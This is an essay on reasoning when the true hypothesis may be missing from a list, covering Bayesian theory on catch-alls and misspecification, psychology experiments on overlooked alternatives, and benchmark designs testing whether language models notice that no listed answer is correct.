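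The likelihood of the catch-all can matter even when its prior is very small. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows why with an urn of 10^15 balls and 26 theories about its contents. According to Theory A, which has a prior of about 0.5, every ball is marked A except for one marked Z. Theory B, with a prior of about 0.25, is the same but with B in place of A, and so on, with the prior halving each time. According to Theory Z, which has a prior of only about 15 in a billion, every ball is marked Z.

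Suppose you draw a Z. Theory Z predicted this with certainty, while every other theory gave it a probability of one in 10^15, so the probability of theory A should fall from 50% to less than one in a million. But if you had simplified the calculation by leaving out theories X, Y and Z, whose priors add up to only about one in ten million, theory A would stay at about 50%, because all the remaining theories made the draw equally improbable.

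The posterior probability of the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, depends on how its prior multiplied by its likelihood compares with the sum of the same product over the listed hypotheses. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we can ignore unknown theories only if we are certain that none of them explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably probable. Often neither condition holds when scientists observe something very surprising.

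The second condition needs care because a low likelihood doesn't always mean a poor fit. If we record the exact order of 20 tosses of a fair coin, every order has a probability below one in a million, including those that look ordinary. To judge the fit, we have to compare the result with those the hypothesis usually produces. The 0.4% probability of 18 or more heads is one such comparison.

### Settling on the closest false hypothesis

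Statisticians speak of *misspecification* when none of the models in a set matches the process that produced the data. More data can then push the posterior probability of a false hypothesis towards 1 instead of revealing the problem. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and 100 tosses give 90 heads. If the list contains only 0.5 and 0.6, the odds in favour of 0.6 rise from 17 to 1 after 20 tosses to about 1.4 million to 1 after 100.

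Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result about such cases. Under certain conditions, as the data grow, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if none of them is true. They are the listed hypotheses closest to the truth, in a sense of closeness called *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. To calculate it, take the probability that the true process gives to each possible result, divide by the probability that the hypothesis gives to it, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the results that the true process produces. For a coin with true bias *q* and a hypothesis that the bias is *p*, it is

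D(*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The divergence is zero when the hypothesis is true and positive otherwise. With *q* = 0.9, it is about 0.226 for a bias of 0.6 and 0.368 for a bias of 0.5. If the priors are equal, the odds in favour of 0.6 after *n* tosses are roughly

e^(*n* × (0.368 − 0.226)).

Each toss multiplies the odds by about 1.15 on average, so the odds grow exponentially. The formula depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so the odds would grow just as fast if both hypotheses were further from the truth by the same amount. The posterior therefore doesn't show that the leading hypothesis has a divergence of 0.226 from the truth, however many tosses there are. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior also concentrates near the available points closest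 to the truth in models too flexible to be described by a finite set of numbers.

The closest hypothesis in this sense may not be the most useful one. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the list contains only a fair coin and a coin with two heads. The first tail permanently rules out the two-headed coin, which gave tails a probability of zero. The posterior then settles on the fair coin, although always predicting heads, as the two-headed hypothesis does, would be right 99% of the time. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) says that the effect of misspecification on what scientists want to know can range from "non-existent to profound".

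Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle. For example, if a fair coin is tossed and the list contains only the biases 0.4 and 0.6, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them depend on how far heads are ahead of tails. When heads lead by ten, the odds favour 0.6 by 58 to 1, and the reverse holds when tails lead by ten. If the tossing never stops, both leads will keep recurring, so the posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in each of the two false hypotheses.

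In these examples, the learner's beliefs have no effect on the coin. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies learners whose beliefs guide their actions and whose actions affect what they observe next. When the learner's model is misspecified, even the actions sometimes fail to settle. A scientist who uses current beliefs to choose the next experiment is in a similar position.

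### Leaving the catch-all without a number

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a catch-all but giving it no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this idea into *open-minded Bayesianism*. They illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she first thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, she should now be almost certain that this one is careless.

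But the result was very improbable even for a careless kitchen, so she thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. Ordinary Bayesian calculation cannot add this hypothesis, because one that was not on the list has in effect a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is still zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn let her take the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, give it a prior as if it had been on the list from the start, and recalculate. The odds between the two old hypotheses stay the same. If all three have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

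This is a sensible way to add a hypothesis once somebody has thought of it. But the inspector can't use it to work out how likely her list was to be incomplete, and Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their framework. They also accept that she can base her beliefs on her probabilities only while she supposes that the truth is on her current list. This is still true after she adds the third hypothesis. One contaminated ingredient in all five dishes would also have made every test positive, and it isn't on her list.

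The philosopher John Earman worried that if each new theory takes its prior from the catch-all, less and less probability will be left for later theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never specifying the catch-all's probability. But Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, find it unclear what such an indefinite probability means, or whether it limits the prior a new hypothesis can take.

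They also prove that the method lacks a guarantee of ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If the true hypothesis is on a fixed list of this kind, the learner's predictions will almost surely come to agree with it. If the list can grow, an endless supply of false hypotheses made to fit the past can prevent this. For example, after 20 tosses, somebody could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did, and that the next toss will be heads. This hypothesis gives the past data a probability of one, which gives it a huge advantage over hypotheses about the coin's bias. If the next toss is tails, somebody can propose a new hypothesis that fits all 21 tosses.

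Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by not counting old data as support for new hypotheses. If somebody proposes a bias of 0.9 after the first 20 tosses, that hypothesis starts at its prior and only later tosses can change its probability. Suppose its prior is 10% and the next 20 tosses again give 18 heads. Its posterior then rises to about 92%. This prevents people from gaining support for a hypothesis by fitting it to past data, but the inspector can no longer use her five positive tests to support the idea of contaminated strips. She would have to run a new test, for example on something she knows to be sterile. That seems reasonable when new tests are easy to run, but losing the use of old data is a serious problem for someone who studies fossils or the early universe.

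### Checking a model without an alternative

The figure of 0.4% already suggested that something was wrong with the coin hypotheses, without a catch-all or any other alternative. The statistician George Box and others built this kind of reasoning into Bayesian practice, and Gelman and Shalizi defend it as an essential part of data analysis. They don't think that "none of the above" can be added as one more hypothesis, partly because of Fitelson and Thomason's result. Instead they recommend a *posterior predictive check*, which works like this:

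1. Calculate the posteriors as usual.
2. Simulate many new data sets of the same size, choosing a hypothesis for each one according to the posteriors.
3. Choose some feature of the data and see how often the simulations are at least as extreme as the real data.

For the coin, 94% of the simulations use a bias of 0.6 and the rest use 0.5. Only about 3 in 1,000 simulations produce 18 or more heads. This is a reason to suspect that the true hypothesis is missing, and it can be calculated without a likelihood for unknown hypotheses.

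Gelman and Shalizi describe a case in which checking a model against the data changed the conclusion. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King studied what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. They measured how far each state's electoral system favoured one party before and after an election year, and began with the usual model, in which redrawing shifts this advantage by the same amount everywhere. A plot of the data showed that this model was wrong and suggested what was missing from it, because the advantage before an election predicted the advantage afterwards much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. They then fitted a model that allowed for this difference and found that redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had it.

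A failed check can be informative even before anyone has a better theory. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by about 1900 physicists had found enough problems with Newtonian physics, including the orbit of Mercury, to know that something had to change, but did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

Whether a check finds a problem depends on which feature of the data it examines. Suppose 20 tosses give twelve heads followed by eight tails. The number of heads fits a bias of 0.6 perfectly, so a check that counts heads will find no problem. But if the tosses are independent and twelve of them are heads, the chance that all the heads come together at the start or the end is only about 1 in 63,000. Someone who counts the switches between heads and tails will notice this. It helps to have some idea of what might be wrong when choosing the feature, so a check doesn't entirely remove the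 need to imagine alternatives.

A flexible model can also pass a posterior predictive check too easily. If the list had included every possible bias, the posterior would have moved towards 0.9 after 18 heads, and the number of heads would have looked normal. Some statisticians think these checks generally detect too little and have proposed modified versions. Gelman and Shalizi themselves say that passing a check counts in a model's favour only if the check was a severe test in Mayo's sense.

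The opposite problem is a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly rejects a correct model 5% of the time, a correct model will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. A model that is only an approximation, as Gelman and Shalizi think all models in social science are, will eventually fail given enough data. They therefore ask whether the misfit is large enough to affect the conclusion the scientist wants to draw.

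A failed check also doesn't give the probability that the truth is missing. Suppose we have good reason to trust the list of two biases, and give the catch-all a prior of only 0.001, again with all biases equally likely within it. After 18 heads, its posterior is only about 3%, although the check fails as badly as before. It may then be more reasonable to think that something improbable has happened than that the true bias is missing from the list. A check is still very useful for deciding when to start looking for other hypotheses, a step that open-minded Bayesianism leaves out.

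### When a failed search counts as evidence

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that, given some assumptions, scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory after looking hard for one can be a reason to trust the theory. They have in mind fields such as string theory, where scientists cannot yet test a theory directly by experiment.

Their conclusion is about whether a theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. They don't ask whether it is true, because anyone could invent endless variations that make the same predictions. They count two theories as different only if they predict different things and solve the problem in different ways, so changing the value of a parameter doesn't create a new theory. The proof assumes the following:

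1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult they are to find, which includes how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
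4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that we think possible, the larger one makes both failure (at some level of difficulty) and adequacy strictly less likely.

Failing to find an alternative then raises the probability that few exist, which raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

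An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the quality of the search for alternatives. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many. Its chance of being adequate is 90% if there are none and 10% if there are many, so its overall probability starts at 50%. If there are no alternatives, the search always fails. If there are many, it fails 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% when it is hard.

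| What we know about the problem | Probability of adequacy after a failed search |
|---|---|
| It is easy | 77% |
| It is easy or hard, with equal probability | 62% |
| It is hard | 52% |

In the middle row, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is hard, from 50% to 61%. Dawid and colleagues discuss this difficulty. Scientists may have found no alternative because there is none or because the problem is too complicated for them, and the failure can support the second explanation more strongly. The theorem establishes only that the probability of adequacy goes up, and the increase may be only two percentage points.

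Critics have questioned several parts of the argument. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, takes up the second assumption, that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and proves a more general version of the theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, thinks the proof begs the question, because it can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. He has a point, since granting that the number of alternatives affects both the search and the theory's chances means granting most of the conclusion. But these assumptions seem hard to reject in ordinary cases. If ten detectives have spent a year looking for a second suspect and found nobody, that surely adds some support to the case against the first.

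The size of the effect is harder to defend. Tushar Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the effect is significant only with implausible priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the priors it needs are plausible in a successful field of research. He and his colleagues had already suggested estimating these priors from a field's record. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, because if there had been many, the scientists would have been lucky to pick the right ones so often.

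A field's record can also count against the argument. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each overlooked a serious alternative to their own theory of heredity. In the table's terms, heredity was a hard problem, so a failed search for alternatives should have raised anyone's confidence very little. A scientist can learn this from a field's history only after somebody has found the alternatives that earlier searches missed.

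## How people respond to incomplete lists and unexpected results

Psychologists can study overlooked alternatives without waiting for later discoveries to reveal them. They can remove possibilities from a list, or teach people one kind of explanation when another is true, and see how they respond. These experiments provide a human baseline, and testers can reuse their designs with AI systems.

### A fault tree with missing branches

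Engineers use a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches, to estimate how often a system will fail. The estimate leaves out any cause that is missing from the tree. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

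In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) had already tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed college students a tree of reasons a car won't start, with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Other students saw a shorter tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Their instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

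Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches missing from the short tree and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw the short tree should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%.

| | Full tree | Short tree | Short tree, allowing for the missing branches | Short tree, ignoring the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
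| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

We calculated the last column by dividing each full-tree figure by the sum of the four, so that they add up to 100%. Bayes's rule rescales the probabilities of the hypotheses on a list in the same way. The students' answers are very close to this column, as if the missing branches had never existed. Another group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, did slightly better, giving "all other problems" 22.7% when they should have given it 61.1%. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start in the first place.

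Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience gave "all other problems" 21.5% when they should have given it 44.1%. They moved 41% of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems", while students with the same short tree moved only 16%, so Slovic and colleagues seem too harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The samples of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree and 16 the short one), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better for missing branches, though still not enough.

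This design compares one group's estimates with another's, so a tester can use it without knowing how often batteries really fail. It measures whether people are consistent, and even the estimates from the full tree may be wrong.

### Why unnamed possibilities get too little weight

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, which depends on the evidence and examples that come to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis *H* rather than an alternative *A* is

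P(*H*, *A*) = s(*H*) / (s(*H*) + s(*A*)),

where s stands for support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the battery, fuel and engine branches have a total support of 60. The words "all other problems" bring few examples to mind and have a support of 10, so they get 10/70, or 14%. If the tree names the starting system, ignition and mischief, these might have supports of 20, 14 and 5, with 8 for whatever remains. The same set of problems now has a support of 47 and gets 47/107, or 44%.

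Breaking a description into parts in this way is called *unpacking*. According to the theory, unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. A longer list can therefore bias judgments too. The students with the full tree may have assigned too much probability to the starting system just because they saw it named.

The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to one. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues have since reported sums both above and below one in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, and they propose an extension of the theory to account for them. Unpacking still seems a good explanation of the fault-tree result. It also suggests that adding a catch-all such as "none of the above" to a multiple-choice test won't ensure that anyone gives it enough weight. Asking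 people for examples of what the catch-all might contain could help.

A student might also have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the most important problems. The student would then have given "all other problems" a low figure because of a reasonable inference about the list, rather than a failure to imagine what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying the credibility of the cover story, and separately observed which causes people could think of. It makes sense to do the same with a language model, which may also have learned that lists in textbooks and exams usually contain the important answers.

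### Dunbar's genetics laboratory

The missing branches of the fault tree were familiar car problems. Dunbar (1989), in *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, studied whether people could discover a kind of explanation they had not learned. He based the task on work that won François Jacob and Jacques Monod a Nobel Prize in 1965. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present, and Jacob and Monod found that certain genes block production the rest of the time.

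Dunbar first taught 20 undergraduates about a different mechanism, *activation*, in which a controller gene switches the enzyme genes on. He then gave them three new genes, called I, O and P, and asked how these controlled the enzyme genes. The students could remove genes from simulated bacteria, add a second chromosome, and choose how much lactose to supply. The true mechanism was *inhibition*: I and O kept the enzyme genes switched off until lactose arrived. P did nothing. Removing one gene from a bacterium with a single chromosome gave these amounts of enzyme:

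| Gene removed | With 200 micrograms of lactose | Without lactose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| P | 100 | 0 |
| I | 876 | 876 |
| O | 527 | 527 |

All 20 students began by proposing that one or more of the genes worked by activation. If so, removing the activator should have stopped production, but none of the removals did. In the terms used earlier, the students had run an exposing experiment and got a result that none of their hypotheses predicted.

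Six students responded by looking for the gene whose removal left the least enzyme, instead of one whose removal left none. That was P, so they concluded that P was the activator. To believe this, they had to overlook that normal bacteria, which have P, make just as little enzyme. Each had also run at least one experiment that contradicted their conclusion. They saw no need to remove the lactose when looking for an activator, so they never tried it.

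Seven others kept searching for a combination of missing genes that would stop production, and eventually gave up. The remaining seven set out to explain why removing I or O produced so much enzyme. Only five students discovered inhibition, all of them from this last group, and they did so after they had stopped looking for an activator. These five did not differ significantly from the others in how long they worked or how many experiments they ran.

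This doesn't prove that the change of goal caused their success, because students who asked why may have been better at the task anyway. Dunbar therefore ran a second study with 20 new students, in which P really was an activator, while I and O still worked by inhibition. This time 14 discovered inhibition, 11 of them after finding the activator. Dunbar concludes that the goal of finding an activator had kept the first group from considering other mechanisms, and that reaching it freed the second group to do so. This is plausible, but he had also changed the evidence. Removing P now stopped production completely, which may have made it easier to see that I and O had the opposite effect.

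The unsuccessful students are as informative for AI testing as the successful ones. Six accepted a false explanation and seven gave up, but both groups would get the same mark if only the final answer were scored. In real research, giving up would usually do less harm, since it leaves no false explanation for others to build on.

Ding and Li (2025) gave a language model a similar task in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*. The model worked in a computer-supported genetics laboratory on a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, but made only incremental discoveries. It was ChatGPT-4, according to the journal's notice *Does GenAI lack human creativity to achieve scientific discovery?*, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. A current model could pass Dunbar's own task from memory, because Jacob and Monod's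 work is in biology textbooks.

### The 2-4-6 task

Dunbar's students met results that contradicted their hypothesis, but people can also choose tests that will never contradict it, as the psychologist Peter Wason showed in a 1960 experiment. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each one, he said whether it fitted. A natural first guess is "even numbers increasing by two". Someone who tests this guess with 8-10-12, or any other triple that follows it, hears "yes", because the hidden rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". To discover the broader rule, they need to try a triple that breaks the guessed one, such as 1-2-3.

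Only six of Wason's participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who were right at the first attempt had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong at first.

Psychologists took the results of Wason's task as evidence of *confirmation bias*, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In 1987 Klayman and Ha corrected this interpretation. They called a test *positive* if it tries a case that fits the person's hypothesis, and *negative* if it tries one that doesn't. Whether a positive test can refute a false hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose the hidden rule is "even numbers increasing by two" and someone guesses "any increasing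 numbers". The triple 1-5-9 is then a positive test, and the answer "no" refutes the guess. In Wason's task, positive tests can't refute the guess because it is narrower than the rule. If the guess and the rule overlap only partly, either kind of test can refute the guess.

Klayman and Ha's correction also makes sense of much ordinary research. If most hypotheses in a field are false, scientists who test cases where a hypothesis predicts an effect will often find that it is wrong. But nobody knows in advance whether a hypothesis is too broad or too narrow, so it seems wise to also test some cases where it predicts no effect.

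### Language models playing the same game

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's game for language models. Each starting triple fitted four rules, and each of those was the hidden rule in some games. For example, 79, 43 and 31 are all prime, are all positive, never increase, and include at least one prime. In each of up to 45 turns, a model gave its current guess, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. Five models that answered directly found the rule in 6% to 33% of games. Six that first wrote out a long chain of reasoning found it in 21% to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

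The top score matches the 72% of Wason's participants who eventually succeeded, but the comparison is weak. Wason used one rule and a 45-minute limit, and his participants learned whether each rule they announced was right. The models had to discover many different rules, but they could guess on every turn. A game counted as a success if any guess was correct, even if the model abandoned it on the next turn.

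Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In one, they told the model to take a property of its last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. In the other, they asked it to find two complementary rules, DAX and MED, so that a triple outside one rule was an example of the other instead of a mistake. With these prompts, the average success rate of models that reasoned at length rose from 42% to 56%. For models that answered directly, the DAX and MED prompt lowered the average rate from 19% to 13%. Training models to imitate the prompted behaviour also helped them in a different rule-discovery game.

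The prompts are fairly good evidence that trying to refute guesses helps, because they changed how the same models tested their guesses. But other things matter too. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% when it reasoned at length instead of answering directly, even though it tried to refute its guesses much less often.

A model may recognise the 2-4-6 task from its training data, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. For example, a model might see three kinds of vertebrate when the hidden rule is "animals". It had 20 turns to test other triples and announce a rule, and was told whether each announced rule was correct. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of 12 models, finding the rule in 75% of 100 games. About 27% of its tests were positive. For the models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and none of these models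 found the rule in more than 41% of games. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5-Nano found it in only 12%.

A second copy of each model judged the triples and announcements, so its errors could have misled the player. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample of the judgements. They found that the share of positive tests strongly predicted failure, while the judge's errors made no clear difference.

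In both games the model had to think of the hypotheses itself, which is closer to research than choosing from a fixed list. But when a model is told that the rule it announced is wrong, it doesn't have to discover this from the evidence, as a scientist would. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose starting words that encourage guesses narrower than the hidden rule. A model that always tested outside its current guess would have an advantage in their game, but it could do badly when its guesses were too broad. To find out whether a model can tell when to test outside its guess and when to test inside it, a tester would need to mix games that encourage narrow guesses with games that encourage broad ones.

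## Testing whether a model says that no listed hypothesis fits

In the rule-discovery games, a model had to think of its own hypotheses. A simpler test gives the model a list and checks whether it notices that the right answer isn't there. For example, a shop takes 15% off a 40-euro shirt, and the question is what the shirt now costs. The options are 25, 30, 34 and 36 euros. The test works like this:

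1. Choose a question with a known answer, here 34 euros.
2. Check that the model picks this answer when it is on the list.
3. Replace it with another wrong answer, such as 38 euros, so that the length of the list gives nothing away.
4. Ask again, and record whether the model raises a flag or picks a wrong option.

A model that calculates the price and looks for 34 will not find it. A model that picks the closest number will answer 36.

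### Three ways to leave room for a flag

The tester can include "none of the above" among the options. This measures whether a model can recognise that the right answer is missing when the options remind it of that possibility. Replies are easy to score because each is still a single letter. But if the list has three wrong answers and "none of the above", a model that guesses at random will pick "none of the above" a quarter of the time and seem to have noticed that the right answer is missing.

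Another version leaves out the "none of the above" option, but the instructions still tell the model that it may say no answer is right. To do so, the model has to reject the whole list instead of choosing from it.

In the third version, the prompt doesn't invite the model to say that none of the hypotheses fits. This most resembles a researcher giving an agent three hypotheses and asking which one explains the data. It measures whether the model checks the list without being asked. A failure is harder to interpret here, because the model may have noticed the problem but still picked an option as instructed. The tester has to read the whole reply to find out.

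The wording of the option for rejecting the listed answers also matters. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the right answers to 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which is a different claim from "none of the above". The shirt question gives enough information to solve it, so a model that had worked out 34 euros would be right not to choose this option. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates a model's doubt about its own answer from its judgement that a question should not be answered at all, and "I abstain" alone could mean either.

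### Why every incomplete list needs a complete partner

Suppose a tester gives two systems 100 incomplete lists. System A flags 90 of them and system B flags 60, so A seems better. The tester then gives both systems the same questions with the right answers restored. These are matched pairs, and they change the picture:

| | Incomplete lists flagged | Complete lists flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
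| System A | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 0.25 |
| System B | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.9 |

The *hit rate* is the share of incomplete lists that a system flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of complete lists that it flags. System A flags nearly every list, so a flag from it is only weak evidence that a list is incomplete.

The last column combines the two rates. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people can tell a faint signal from noise. Imagine that a system gives each list a score for how badly the options fit, and flags every list that scores above some threshold. The scores vary, but they are higher on average for incomplete lists. If the scores for both kinds of list follow normal curves with the same spread, *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the two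 rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. This gives a d′ of 1.28 − 1.04, or about 0.25, for A and 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9, for B. A system that flags both kinds of list equally often has a d′ of zero. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates but leaves d′ the same, so d′ measures how well a system tells the lists apart, regardless of how readily it flags them.

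The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common incomplete lists are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lists are incomplete. A flags 90 of the incomplete lists and 765 of the 900 complete ones, so about 11% of its flags are right, barely more than the 10% expected from flagging lists at random. B flags 60 incomplete lists and 45 complete ones, so about 57% of its flags are right. If half the lists were incomplete, about 51% of A's flags and 92% of B's would be right. A test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete lists can therefore make flags look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

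The complete lists should come from the same questions as the incomplete ones. If the incomplete lists came from a harder exam, a system that flagged every question it found difficult would seem to detect missing answers.

AbstentionBench, a large collection of such tests, includes both answerable and unanswerable questions for this reason. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the benchmark's 20 datasets and uses 8,220 questions from them, of which 44.7% have no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false assumption, some are ambiguous, and some ask about things that nobody knows. A good overall score therefore doesn't show that a model would notice a missing hypothesis.

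### Tests of earlier models

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took questions that a model answered correctly with the options in any order, and replaced the right answer with "None of the above". The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, and from a set of medical exams. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 60% of the time and GPT-3.5 chose it 24% of the time. The smaller Llama 3 8B chose it 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options.

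The paper's title gives the researchers' explanation, which they tested by turning each option into a true-or-false question. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right MMLU answers but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers and rejected 42% of the wrong ones. These models could apparently pick the best option reliably while also marking several others true. Such a model would probably not reject the whole list after the best option was removed, because it would still accept some of the others.

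GPT-4o mini did worse when it had only permission to reject the list. After seeing two worked examples, it chose a printed "None of the above" on 51% of the MMLU questions. When an instruction allowed it to reply "no answer", it did so on 33%. (In that version, Wang and colleagues had also replaced the right answer with meaningless symbols, so the instruction was not the only difference.)

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, compared 28 models' MMLU scores with earlier results from students. In one study of students, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score also fell by about a third, from 90.1% to 60.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The students and the models answered different questions, so the similar figures don't show that they made mistakes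 for the same reason.

Tam and colleagues also replaced a wrong answer with "none of the above", and scores changed little. The drop therefore came from removing the right answer, not from adding an unusual option. The drop was smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. They suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a maths problem and then check whether it is listed, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options.

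They then trained Llama 3 8B on questions whose correct answer was missing from the list. Its score rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64% to 55% when "none of the above" was wrong. A test with only incomplete lists would have shown only the gain.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, looked at the models' working as well as their final choices. They gave five models 300 school maths problems with five options each, and the last option was always right. GPT-3.5 chose the last option on 16.67% of the problems when it was worded "Something else" and on 32.33% when it was worded "None of the above". With 11 options, the difference almost disappeared (11.33% against 12.00%). They compared the two wordings only on GPT-3.5, so the size of the effect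 is weak evidence about newer models, but it is a good reason to report the exact wording.

GPT-3.5's reasoning was correct on 80% of the "Something else" problems, but the models often chose the listed option closest to their own result instead. GPT-4o, by contrast, chose "Something else" on 97.67% of the problems, though its reasoning was correct on only 92.67%. A model that makes a mistake will also reject the list if its wrong result isn't there, and the tester will count this as a hit. If the list included the right answer, the same mistake could produce a false alarm.

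Medical questions gave similar results. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answers to questions from the MedQA medical benchmark with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, answered 63 of 68 questions correctly before the change and 57 after it. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't, fell from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues treat such drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. That is possible, but a model could also reason well about a patient and still assume that one of the listed answers is right.

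### Results with 2026 models

Newer models do much better on this kind of medical question. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed the right answer from 100 MedQA questions and included the option "None of the other answers is correct". Claude Opus 4.8 chose that option 82 times, GPT-5.5 chose it 88 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it 94 times. With the original lists, they answered 92, 94 and 96 questions correctly. However, the models received an extra instruction about the "none" option only when something was missing. A model could have scored well by choosing that option whenever the instruction appeared, so the test doesn't fairly measure how often models would choose it when a listed answer was correct.

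Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answers from 1,118 maths questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". A right answer would earn four points, a wrong one would lose one, and abstaining scored zero. To make sure the models knew the answers, Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that each model had solved in every earlier run. On those questions, the models still picked a wrong option 10% (GPT-5), 9% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 19% (Claude Sonnet 5) of the time.

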